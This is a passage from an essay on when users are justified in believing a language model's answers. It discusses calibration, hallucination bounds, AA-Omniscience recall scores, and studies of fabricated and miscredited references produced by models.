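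These failures occur in practice. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that LLaMA3's expected calibration error was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in other languages. A predictor calibrated for a topic as a whole can also be miscalibrated for some answers within it. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) examined a predictor of whether a model's answers were right that they had already calibrated by topic. Among computer-security answers that it gave a 70–80% chance of being right, its average confidence was 76.1%, and 74.7% were right. But when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The predictor's average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

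One reply is to calibrate within many overlapping groups, which researchers call multicalibration. A standard procedure finds the combination of group and confidence level whose error adds most to the Brier score, replaces the confidence there with the observed success rate, and repeats until the remaining errors are small. In the example with 1,000 answers, it would lower the confidence for answers about awards from 90% to 60%. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the group's share of the answers times the square of the change in confidence, which here is 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009. When Fedorova and colleagues added groups defined by features of the written reasoning, the Brier score fell by 4.5–15.0% on four sets of questions, compared with calibrating by topic alone.

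Multicalibration narrows the problem but doesn't remove it, because each group needs enough checked answers to estimate a success rate. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that nobody can measure the probability of a single outcome, but we can measure averages over large groups and reject any forecaster whose predictions don't match them. A confidence of 90% may therefore have passed many tests, but no test shows that 90% is the right number for a particular claim.

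Höltgen would deny that there is a uniquely right number. He holds that every probability depends on a method of prediction, including a choice of which features of the case to consider. Doctors told Angelina Jolie she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably because that was the rate among women with the same genetic mutation. Other doctors might have used a different group and given a different figure. Even so, few people would say that the 87% figure gave her no reason to act.

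The objection applies to more than language models, and it shows that users should prefer the success rate for the narrowest relevant group with enough data. The objection matters more when some answers have higher stakes than others. Calibration over 1,000 trivia answers protects someone who cares about the total score, but it offers much less protection to someone who uses one answer about a drug interaction to decide what to take.

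### A number without a reason

Aafira can explain why she is 90% sure, but a user who reads "I am 90% sure" in a chat window can't say what supports the answer. An access internalist may conclude that the user has been told how confident to be but given no reason for that confidence.

A user who has seen the model's record, though, has a reason that an access internalist can accept, just as with a plain success rate. That reason is indirect, since it isn't about the IEEE or its booklet, but many good reasons are indirect.

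The missing explanation still makes it hard to follow Lange's advice to combine a system's output with the rest of one's evidence. Suppose the user later finds a web page that names Sugeno. The page should make the user more confident only if it is independent of what the model learned. If the model learned from that page, the 90% already reflects it. Without an explanation, the user may not know which is the case.

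*What is justified credence?* raises the deeper objection that neither Dunn's nor Tang's proposal explains why anyone should value justified credences. Model A's numbers, for example, are perfectly calibrated but nearly useless for choosing what to believe. According to the paper, the proposals pick out the right credences for the wrong reason, and a better account would start from what makes a credence valuable.

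### When nobody can check the answer

Measuring calibration requires an answer key, and many questions that people ask chatbots don't have one. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Shai Vardi and João Sedoc propose judging a recommendation by how stable it is. They ask a model to choose between two options, such as a laptop or a tablet for college students, and then apply four tiers of tests:

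- **Repetition:** ask the same question ten more times.
- **Rewording:** swap the order of the options, for example, or ask which is worse.
- **Narrower cases:** ask about engineering students.
- **Broader or related cases:** ask about high-school students.

A recommendation that changes under repetition or rewording has "no warrant". One that first changes in a narrower case has "conditional" warrant, and one that changes only in a broader or related case has "basic" warrant. One that never changes has "strong" warrant.

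Vardi and Sedoc tried this on 100 questions with seven models. Warrant tended to be stronger on questions where people agreed more with one another, and the correlation was statistically significant for six of the models. The tests also gave information that the models' stated confidence did not. Two models were 100% confident about whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, yet both changed their answers when the question was repeated and reworded. Another model was only 45% confident about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but its recommendation passed every test.

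None of this shows that a stable recommendation is right. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could receive strong warrant for everything, and that repeated testing won't remove an error caused by missing knowledge or a consistent bias. Agreement with people is only indirect evidence, because people can share a mistake.

The scheme also fits the Rosenblatt question poorly, since that question has a known answer and no obvious narrower cases. We can still repeat and reword the question, but a model can give the same wrong name every time, so these checks are better at exposing bad answers than at confirming good ones. If a model names Sugeno six times in ten and Schmidhuber four times, at most 60% of those replies can be right, because only one of the two people won.

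## How reliable recall is, and for which facts

For questions like the one about the Rosenblatt Award, researchers have answer keys, so they can check a model's answers directly instead of checking whether it repeats itself. Their closed-book tests provide the success rates that reliabilists need, and an internalist who knows them can use them as a reason to believe a model's claims. Those rates rose sharply within a year. In November 2025, the best models were right only slightly more often than wrong on one set of difficult questions. By late 2026, the leading model was right about 87% of the time when it answered, on a version of the test with the easiest questions removed.

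### How a model recalls a fact

Researchers who trace recall inside language models, mostly small ones, usually describe two stages. First, early layers combine the tokens that name the question's subject into one internal representation, and feed-forward layers add information that training has associated with that name. Later layers then use the rest of the question to extract the requested attribute.

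For the Rosenblatt question, the first stage has to identify the award and distinguish it from Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who built an early neural network called the perceptron. The second stage has to select the 2010 recipient. Even if the model learned very little about the award in training, the second stage still produces an answer. Because the question asks for a person and the award is linked to neural networks, a famous neural-network researcher is a likely output. That could explain why DeepSeek named Schmidhuber.

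Repetition matters because some facts follow no pattern. A model can work out a sum it has never seen, but it can't work out from the year 2010 and the name of the award that Sugeno received it. That fact has to have appeared in its training data, preferably many times. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, contrast Einstein's birthday, which many documents mention, with birthdays that appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. They asked a DeepSeek model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as he was born in the autumn.

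### Why training on true text still produces errors

False web pages account for some wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only on true statements would make errors too. Their result is about base models, which have completed the first stage of training (pretraining) but have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test made up of plausible statements, half of them true ones drawn from the same source as the training text and half of them false ones picked at random. Any language model can take this test. We count it as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and as rejecting it otherwise. Then

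err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- **err** is the probability that the model produces a false statement when it writes.
- **err_iiv** is the share of the test that it labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid responses divided by the number of false ones. For one person's birthday there are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio is about 0.005.
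- **δ** measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes statements above the cut-off and how often those same statements occur in the source of the training text.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of failing the test. Suppose the model accepts a share *e* of the false statements. Each statement it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes one of these false statements with a probability of at least *e*. Suppose it also rejects a share *v* of the true text. If the model is calibrated, about the same share of its own writing falls below the cut-off. True statements can make up only a small part of that share, because there are few of them and each has a low probability, so the rest must be false. The model therefore writes false statements at a rate of at least *e* + *v*, minus the two corrections. Since half the test is true and half is false,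 *e* + *v* is twice the share that the model labels wrongly. A model that mislabels 10% of a test about birthdays, with a δ of 0.01, must therefore write false birthdays at least 18% of the time.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model systematically assigned too much or too little probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, and training optimizes for such improvements.

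For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues use the inequality to estimate a minimum error rate from the training text. They call a question a singleton if its answer appears exactly once in that text, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

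The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 1,000 sightings, and 200 were of species seen only once, roughly one in five of the next sightings should be of a new species. In the same way, the singleton rate estimates how often birthdays missing from the training text will come up. The errors fall mainly on these missing birthdays, because a calibrated base model gives a date anyway. They need not fall on birthdays that appeared once, since the model could have memorised those.

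The full bound subtracts some corrections. With *N* training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

With 100 million examples the third term is about 0.015, so if the singleton rate is 20%, the error rate is at least about 18% minus δ. With only 10,000 examples the third term is 0.90, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative at that singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can reduce its error rate to roughly the singleton rate, so for large *N* the bound is close to the lowest error rate such a model can reach.

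Two of the researchers, Kalai and Vempala, had proved a narrower version in 2024, without prompts or "I don't know" responses. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, they point out that their argument gives no statistical reason for errors on facts that tend to appear more than once, or on systematic facts such as sums. The fact about Sugeno appears at least twice, in the IEEE's booklet and in the magazine, so the theorem doesn't imply that a model must get it wrong. A model may still get it wrong, because the theorem sets only a minimum for errors.

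The assumptions are strict. The training text contains no falsehoods, each fact is random, independent of the others and written in only one way, and users ask each question as often as it appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if the text contains falsehoods or states facts in several ways. Errors should also increase if users ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them, which seems likely, since users already know more about famous people. But errors should decrease when facts aren't random. Many real facts are partly predictable, and a model that has learned which researchers work on neural networks or fuzzy sets can at least narrow down the candidates for an award.

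The bound doesn't rule out a model that avoids errors by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers from a database and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and never errs. Their inequality allows for this through δ. If a model says "I don't know" for every birthday it never saw, it writes those words far more often than the training text did, so δ rises to about 20% and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to about zero. The theorem is therefore compatible with chatbots that don't make things up, but it shows that pretraining alone won't produce them. Developers have to teach abstention afterwards, despite tests that reward guessing.

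### A closed-book test that penalises wrong answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) measure how often finished models get facts wrong. Their paper, *AA-Omniscience*, describes a test of 6,000 questions that they built at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources, then discarded or revised those that were too easy or ambiguous. To answer one of them, a model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

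The models get no documents and no search tool. Their instructions ask for just the answer, and tell them that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Another model then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of answers in those four groups, the three measures are:

- **Accuracy** = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*), the share of all questions that the model gets right.
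- **Hallucination rate** = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), the share of wrong answers among the questions that it doesn't get right.
- **Net score** = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*), which runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer cancels a right one, and abstaining costs nothing.

Only three of the first 36 models had a net score above zero, which is what a model would get by declining every question. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were more accurate, at 39% to Claude's 36%, but they were more likely than Claude to give a wrong answer instead of declining. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was released days later and scored 13. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, its higher score came mainly from its accuracy, which was 14 percentage points above Grok 4's.

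Artificial Analysis now uses version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than on the old one. Even so, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

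Other tests had similar results. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 35% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on FACTS Parametric, another test of recall, and 55% lower on a companion test that allows search.

### Which figure a reliabilist needs

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get fully right, so it can be much higher than the chance that an answer is false. Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, and its net score (right minus wrong) is 67, so it must get about 12% wrong. It abstains or is only partly right on the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 / 21, or about 57%. But of the questions it answers either rightly or wrongly, it gets only 12 / 91 wrong, or about 13%.

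That last figure is the model's selective accuracy, the share of correct answers among the questions it answered. A reliabilist needs this figure because a user forms a belief about the Rosenblatt Award only if the model names somebody. Accuracy counts an abstention as a failure, although an abstention gives the user nothing false to believe. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, and a user who needs the model can't tell which questions those are.

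The table gives all these figures for five models. The figures for wrong answers and selective accuracy are calculated from the published measures and exclude partly correct answers. If we count those as failures, Fable 5.2's selective accuracy could be below 87%, but no lower than 79%.

| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
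| Claude 4.5 Haiku | First | 16% | 22% | 26% | 42% |
| GPT-5 (high) | First | 39% | 49% | 81% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | First | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | First | 36% | 31% | 48% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 87% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the models in the first release, yet its answers were the least likely of these five to be true. It abstained often, but it recalled so few of the facts that its wrong answers still outnumbered its right ones. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy of about 53% and net score of 13 imply that it answered about 40% of the questions wrongly and hardly ever abstained, so its hallucination rate was very high. But its selective accuracy was about 57%, the highest of the 2025 models in the table.

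The low hallucination rate of the Gemini 4 models therefore needs an accuracy to go with it. If a model has accuracy *A* and hallucination rate *H*, its selective accuracy is

*A* / (*A* + *H*(1 − *A*)).

The rankings limit how high accuracy (*A*) can be for the two Gemini models. Fable 5.2, at three different settings, has the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would beat that score if it answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly, so neither Gemini model is that accurate. At 65% accuracy, such a model's selective accuracy would be about 98%, and at 40% it would be 94%. It would fall below Fable 5.2's 87% only if accuracy were under about 21%. That is very unlikely for Carbon, since Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked it first on AA-Omniscience at launch, at a higher reasoning setting. Argon's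 accuracy is less certain, although Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of its gains in overall intelligence to fewer hallucinations.

If Carbon gets 60% right, then out of 1,000 questions it would give 600 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and no definite answer to the other 384. Fable 5.2 would give 790 right answers and 120 wrong ones. Carbon's answers would be much safer to believe, though Fable 5.2 would leave far fewer questions unanswered. A reliabilist who asks only whether a given answer is justified should prefer Carbon.

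LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A model that small can't have stored many of the answers, so it presumably abstains on most questions. If its accuracy were 5%, a hallucination rate of 8% would mean a selective accuracy of only about 40%.

### Domain, rarity and wording

All of these figures are averages, so they depend on which questions were chosen. With 3,000 questions, the margin of sampling error on Fable 5.2's 87% is only about 1.3 percentage points. How well the 87% applies to a user's question depends much more on whether that question resembles those 3,000.

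The best model varied by domain in the first results. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science. A model's overall rank is therefore a poor guide to whether it is the best source on a particular subject. Results for narrower topics are less precise because they are based on fewer questions. The original 42 topics had an average of 143 questions each, which is enough to measure a success rate near 50% only to within about 8 points, and none of them was as narrow as engineering prizes.

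**Rarity** is harder to measure, because few people outside a company can count how often its training text states a fact. Jackson and colleagues sorted their questions by subject, not frequency, but they kept questions that only an expert should be able to answer and checked their difficulty on leading models, which favours rarely mentioned facts. A model's success rate on everyday facts, such as the capital of Mongolia, should therefore be well above its AA-Omniscience score, and its rate on facts that appear in a single document could be well below it. Among models whose parameters are public, larger ones had higher accuracy, as we would expect if they can store more rare facts. They did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, so a model that stores more facts isn't necessarily better at telling which ones it lacks.

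**Wording** can determine whether a model recalls a fact it has stored. Kalai and colleagues list the reversal curse among the known causes of errors. A model that has learned "A is B" may fail when the question starts from B. For example, a biography of Sugeno names him first and then lists his honours, but the question about the Rosenblatt award gives the award and asks for the winner. An awards booklet that names each prize and then its winner would prepare a model better for that question.

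A question can also be hard because of how the model receives it. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, when it contains one. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spells the word out and counts correctly. This kind of reasoning helps less with recalling a prizewinner, because the model can't work out a name it hasn't stored.

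Tests also use clearer wording than users do. The system that wrote the AA-Omniscience questions changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. A user may well ask the first version, which the published success rates don't cover. All the AA-Omniscience questions are in English, and many of the sources are from English-speaking countries.

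Accuracy also depends on how precise an answer has to be. Under the marking instructions, "1.5" is wrong if the answer is version 1.5.0 of a piece of software, though many readers would be satisfied with it. Hedged answers are marked as not attempted. In one example, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in epistemology, and the reply is that the model doesn't know, but it could have been Carl Ginet or Alvin Goldman. Ginet is the right answer, so a user would have learned something from that reply. Selective accuracy measures only how far to trust answers that a model gives outright.

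### Facts that change after training ends

Sugeno won the 2010 Rosenblatt Award, and that won't change, but the answer to "Who won the most recent Rosenblatt Award?" can change every year. A model's parameters don't change after training ends, so it can perfectly recall the most recent winner it learned about and still be wrong because someone else has won since.

Suppose a model can correctly name the holders of 1,000 public offices as of the day its training text ends, and 10% of such offices change hands each year. Eighteen months later about 85% of its answers are still true, and after three years about 73%. For a reliabilist, the model's recall has become less reliable even though the model hasn't changed, because some of the offices have new holders.

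Repetition can make outdated answers more likely. Someone who took office a month before the training text ends may appear in far fewer documents than a predecessor who served for ten years. If recall depends on the number of mentions, the model may name the predecessor even though its training text included the change.

AA-Omniscience provides little evidence about any of this. By its own estimate, fewer than 2% of the questions in its first version, released in November 2025, depended on information that first became public that year. Its questions also specify details such as version numbers, so that answers that would otherwise change stay fixed. A user who relies on the 87% figure when asking who runs a company today is applying it to a kind of question the test mostly leaves out. For such a question, the age of the training text is an undercutting defeater for the model's answer.

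People have outdated memories too, but they usually hear about changes that matter to them. A model working from memory alone gets no such updates. A dated answer, such as "as of early 2026, it was X", would remain true even if the fact later changed, and would show the user what to check.

### What the figures mean for the bare answer

The main risk with the answer "Michio Sugeno" is that the fact is obscure, since the date is no problem and the wording is clear. The question comes from a test that was meant to be hard. AA-Omniscience also selects for difficulty, so its scores are a better starting point than a model's record on general knowledge. Based on those scores, the same answer would deserve roughly 50% confidence from Grok 4, about 87% from Fable 5.2, and probably over 90% from Gemini 4 Carbon.

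Those figures need adjusting for how the user asked. AA-Omniscience prompts include an instruction that it is better to admit ignorance than to be wrong, but someone who types in the Rosenblatt question gives no such instruction. Without it, a model may guess where it would otherwise have abstained, and most of the extra answers will probably be wrong. The effect on Fable 5.2 would be limited because it rarely abstains. Even if it guessed wrong on every remaining question, it would still be right 79% of the time. Carbon's advantage depends much more on its abstentions, so a prompt that discouraged them could remove most of that advantage.

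Newer models may also have learned "Michio Sugeno" from SimpleQA's answer key, which is public. That would make their answer more likely to be true, but a correct answer would then be weak evidence of how well they know other prizes. Artificial Analysis guards against this by publishing only a sample of its questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so the models don't seem to have gained much from seeing the public ones.

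Goldman set no minimum for reliability, so 87% may be enough for a reliabilist to call the user's belief justified. But at that rate about one answer in eight is false, which is too many for a journalist about to print the name. The version of the model matters more here than the philosophy. When a company builds a chatbot into its own website, users often don't know which model wrote the answer, so they can't tell whether the 50% or the 87% applies.

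## Whether a model can name its sources without looking them up

A user who can't find out a model's success rate can at least ask the model for a source. Suppose it replies from memory, "Michio Sugeno, according to the IEEE's 2010 awards booklet." The user may want to know whether the booklet exists, whether it lists Sugeno as the winner, and whether the model learned the fact from it. The answers can differ. A model might have learned Sugeno's name from the magazine and correctly guessed that the IEEE publishes a booklet listing him. The booklet would support the claim even though the model didn't get the name from it.

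Readers usually take a reference as assurance that a verifiable source exists and backs the claim. A 2026 letter to The Lancet, whose opening appears in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, treats each reference as an implicit assertion of both. Few readers care where a human author first learned a fact, but for some philosophers, such as Schneider and the preservationists, the origin matters more when a model makes the claim.

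### How often the works exist

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models that had no access to search. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it. The prompt required a title, authors, journal, year and an identifier that a reader could look up. The 26 models came from eight developers, and their release dates ran from March 2023 to May 2026. The researchers then searched for every title in four scholarly indexes and checked near-matches by hand. They sorted 24,518 responses into four groups:

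- **Fabricated (55.4%):** no index contained a work with that title.
- **Verifiable (30.9%):** the paper was real and an identifier led to it.
- **Partial match (12.0%):** the paper was real, but no identifier led to it. One response gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper.
- **Declined (1.7%):** the model refused to give a reference.

Only 14.9% of the responses were correct in every field. The five models released in 2026 did better, with 35.3% fabricated and 31.8% correct in every field. Claude Fable 5.2 came out too late to be tested, and its much better recall of facts may extend to references.

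The passages may have been unusually hard. In 50 of the 69, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was fabricated, so perhaps no well-known paper fits there. The prompt asked for every detail, which may also have led models to invent some. But the researchers didn't check whether the real papers supported the passages, so the share of references that were both accurate and relevant could be well below 14.9%.

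The 50 fabrications came from the audit that Topaz and colleagues described in their Lancet letter. The Decoder reported that they checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million papers and flagged 4,046 as fabricated. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026. Practical Neurology notes that the audit couldn't determine the cause, which might be careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct or paper mills. The audit also didn't estimate how many fabrications it missed. Even so, one flagged reference in 24,000 is far below 55.4%, presumably because most authors check their references or don't get them from a model's memory.

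Models in the later test rarely repeated the published fabrications. The average similarity between the models' titles and the published fabricated ones was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models seem to have been making up new references rather than recalling fabricated ones from their training text.

### Refusals and invented coauthors

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses. It gave one in the other 47.9%, and 21.3% of those references were fabricated (10.2 / 47.9). Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated a reference in 13.0% of its responses and almost never declined, so a reference is more likely to exist if it came from Sonnet 4.5. A journal editor who wants as few fabricated references as possible might still prefer that authors use Opus 4.8.

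Naming a real paper is also easier than describing it correctly. Among the verifiable references, 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% of those that named individual authors had a correct list. Models typically gave the right first author and invented the rest. This accounts for most of the difference between models that found real papers about equally often:

| Model | Verifiable | Authors correct, among verifiable references | Every field correct, among all responses |
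|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

Topaz and colleagues don't establish why models get coauthors wrong so often, but a likely reason is that other papers often mention a work by its first author and year, as in "Sugeno et al., 1985". Training text therefore repeats the first name far more often than the fifth. Long lists also give a model more chances to make a mistake. If it got each of six names right 90% of the time, independently, it would get the whole list right only 53% of the time. This error is fairly harmless for a user who wants to check a claim, since the title still leads to the paper.

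### Famous works and obscure ones

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, gives an example of a fabricated reference that combines real parts. GPT-4.1, asked for papers on a marketing technique, named a nonexistent one by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others. Chitturi and Raghunathan are real coauthors, the journal is real, and part of the title comes from a genuine article by other people.

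Niimi then asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science and checked all 100 by hand. Nineteen didn't exist. For the other 81, Niimi measured how closely the model's version matched the true record. The match improved with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (a correlation of 0.75), and above roughly 1,000 citations the model reproduced the record almost word for word. Citation count is a proxy here for how often a reference appears in the training text.

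This correlation fits the evidence that models recall often-repeated facts best, but it comes from one model and one field. It also covers only real papers, so it applies to how accurately the model described a paper, not to how likely the model was to name a real one.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) provides better evidence on whether the works that models cite exist. Naser collected 69,557 references from ten models and found fabrication rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model fabricated more when the prompt asked for "recent" works than for "seminal" ones. We would expect this if repetition matters, because recent works have had less time to accumulate mentions. The rates are probably slightly too high, since a web search found that 8 of 75 sampled "fabrications" were real.

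Agreement between models, or between runs of the same model, was a useful sign that a work existed. Works named by at least three models were real 95.6% of the time, and works that one model named in at least two runs of the same prompt were real 88.9% of the time. But models are most likely to agree on famous works, and a famous work may not support the claim it is cited for.

The IEEE's booklet is neither famous nor often cited, so a model probably wouldn't remember it well. But a model that knows the IEEE gives the award could guess that the IEEE publishes a list of winners. It would then give a real reference that supports the claim without remembering any document, and the user couldn't tell that it had guessed.

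### Tracing errors to particular neurons

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, examined a model's internals to find the source of these errors. They first collected 108,000 computer science references from nine models, which again got author names wrong more often than any other field. When asked for 15 references at a time, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, got 40.2% of the titles right but only 13.1% of the author lists. Changing the citation style made no measurable difference.

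They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether a field was wrong. Each probe could distinguish right from wrong entries in the field it was trained on, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.92, but did little better than chance on the other fields. Activations that indicate a wrong title therefore barely help predict whether the author list is wrong, which fits the many citations of real papers with invented coauthors.

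To find the neurons involved, Chen and colleagues measured how much each of 1.77 million neurons contributed to its layer's output. They fitted a statistical model that predicted errors from as few neurons as possible, repeated this on 20 random halves of the data, and kept the neurons that it selected in more than 60% of the repeats. If higher activity in one of these neurons went with more errors, they tried changing it:

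- Multiplying the activity of the 224 title neurons by four cut the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 4.7%. Silencing them raised it to 82.8%.
- Silencing the 78 author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%.
- Silencing randomly chosen neurons lowered accuracy in every field.

The gains are uncertain. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so a gain of six percentage points means about six references, and silencing the neurons for journal and conference names made those names less accurate. Amplifying neurons sharply reduced title accuracy, but the researchers never amplified random neurons for comparison, and a large enough disturbance almost anywhere might damage recall. The probe results are firmer and suggest that a model can contain information about which parts of its reference are wrong even when the reference it writes contains no sign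 of doubt.

### Training a model to remember its sources

Ordinary training text rarely puts a document's name next to each fact in it, so a model gets little practice at connecting the two. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to teach this connection in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They generated 100,000 short documents about fictitious people and followed every sentence with its document's identifier, which was based on the people's surnames. They trained a small model (1.1 billion parameters) on all the documents, then taught it to answer questions about half of them and to give the identifier of the supporting document.

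The researchers tested the model on the other half. It answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and when its answer was right, its first choice of document was correct 47.3% of the time. Putting the identifier only at the end of each document worked poorly, apparently because the model connected it with the whole document rather than with single facts. It worked better if the model recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier. The model also needed several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders.

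Apart from those reordered copies, each fact appeared in only one document, so the document that supported an answer was also the one the model had learned it from. In real text, a fact rarely appears in only one document. More than one document mentions Sugeno's award, for example.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used more realistic text from Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers, along with some invented documents that no model had seen before. The collection had 390 million tokens, and each document's title served as its identifier. In "passive indexing", the model was trained on each document with its title at the end. "Active indexing" added 2.75 billion tokens of practice material written by other language models. Some of this material named a document and asked about its contents, so that the model practised recalling facts from a source. The rest asked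 questions that drew on several documents and gave answers that cited a title for each statement, so that the model also practised recalling the source of a fact.

The table gives the share of correct citations for a model with 7 billion parameters and for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1, which had none of this training.

| Questions based on | Passive indexing | Active indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
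| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | Not tested |

The comparison puts GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage, because Huang and colleagues could restrict only their own models to titles in the collection, and a language model had made up the titles of some of the web pages. Still, GPT-4.1's answers about the scientific papers scored 93.0% for accuracy, against 66.6% for the small model's, so a model can know a great deal without being able to say where it is written.

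Restricting citations to existing titles prevented fabricated references but not incorrect ones. After active indexing, about three in four citations for the invented documents still pointed to the wrong document. An incorrect reference to a real work can waste more of a reader's time than a fabricated one, because the reader has to read the work to discover the mistake.

Some correct citations could be guesses. On the Wikipedia questions, a version of the model with neither kind of indexing got 20.0% right, probably because the title of a Wikipedia article is often just the name of its subject. Huang and colleagues tested for guessing in a separate experiment that used only the invented documents. For more than 90% of the statements, at least one wrong title was closer in meaning to the statement than the right title was. The model was still right about 40% of the time on the statements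 for which the titles helped least, so it had learned real connections between facts and documents.

Tests on the same set of documents showed that a model can recognise a text without being able to name it as the source of an answer. After repeated passive indexing, the model named the correct title 74.6% of the time when it saw the full text, but 6.0% of the time when it saw only a question and its own answer. With active indexing, the figures were 95.2% and 54.2%.

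Active indexing takes a lot of extra training, since the practice material was about seven times as long as the documents. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to cite only sources known to be reliable. A developer could include the IEEE's booklets, for instance, but only if they thought to do so.

### Tracing an answer from outside the model

Researchers can also leave the model alone and search its training text for the passages behind an answer. One approach is to ask what the model would have answered if a given passage had not been in the training text. Retraining it once for every passage would be hopelessly expensive, so **influence functions** estimate the effect from a single trained model:

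influence of *z* on *q* = *g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*).

Here *z* is a training passage and *q* is the question with its answer. *g*(*z*) lists how much a small change in each parameter would change the model's error on the passage, and *g*(*q*) does the same for the answer. If the two lists point the same way, learning the passage also made the answer more probable, so the score is high. *H* describes how sharply the average error on the training text curves as the parameters change, and its inverse corrects for how easily the parameters move in each direction. For a model with billions of parameters, *H* is far too large to invert, so researchers use approximations. The theory also assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the error, which it rarely does.

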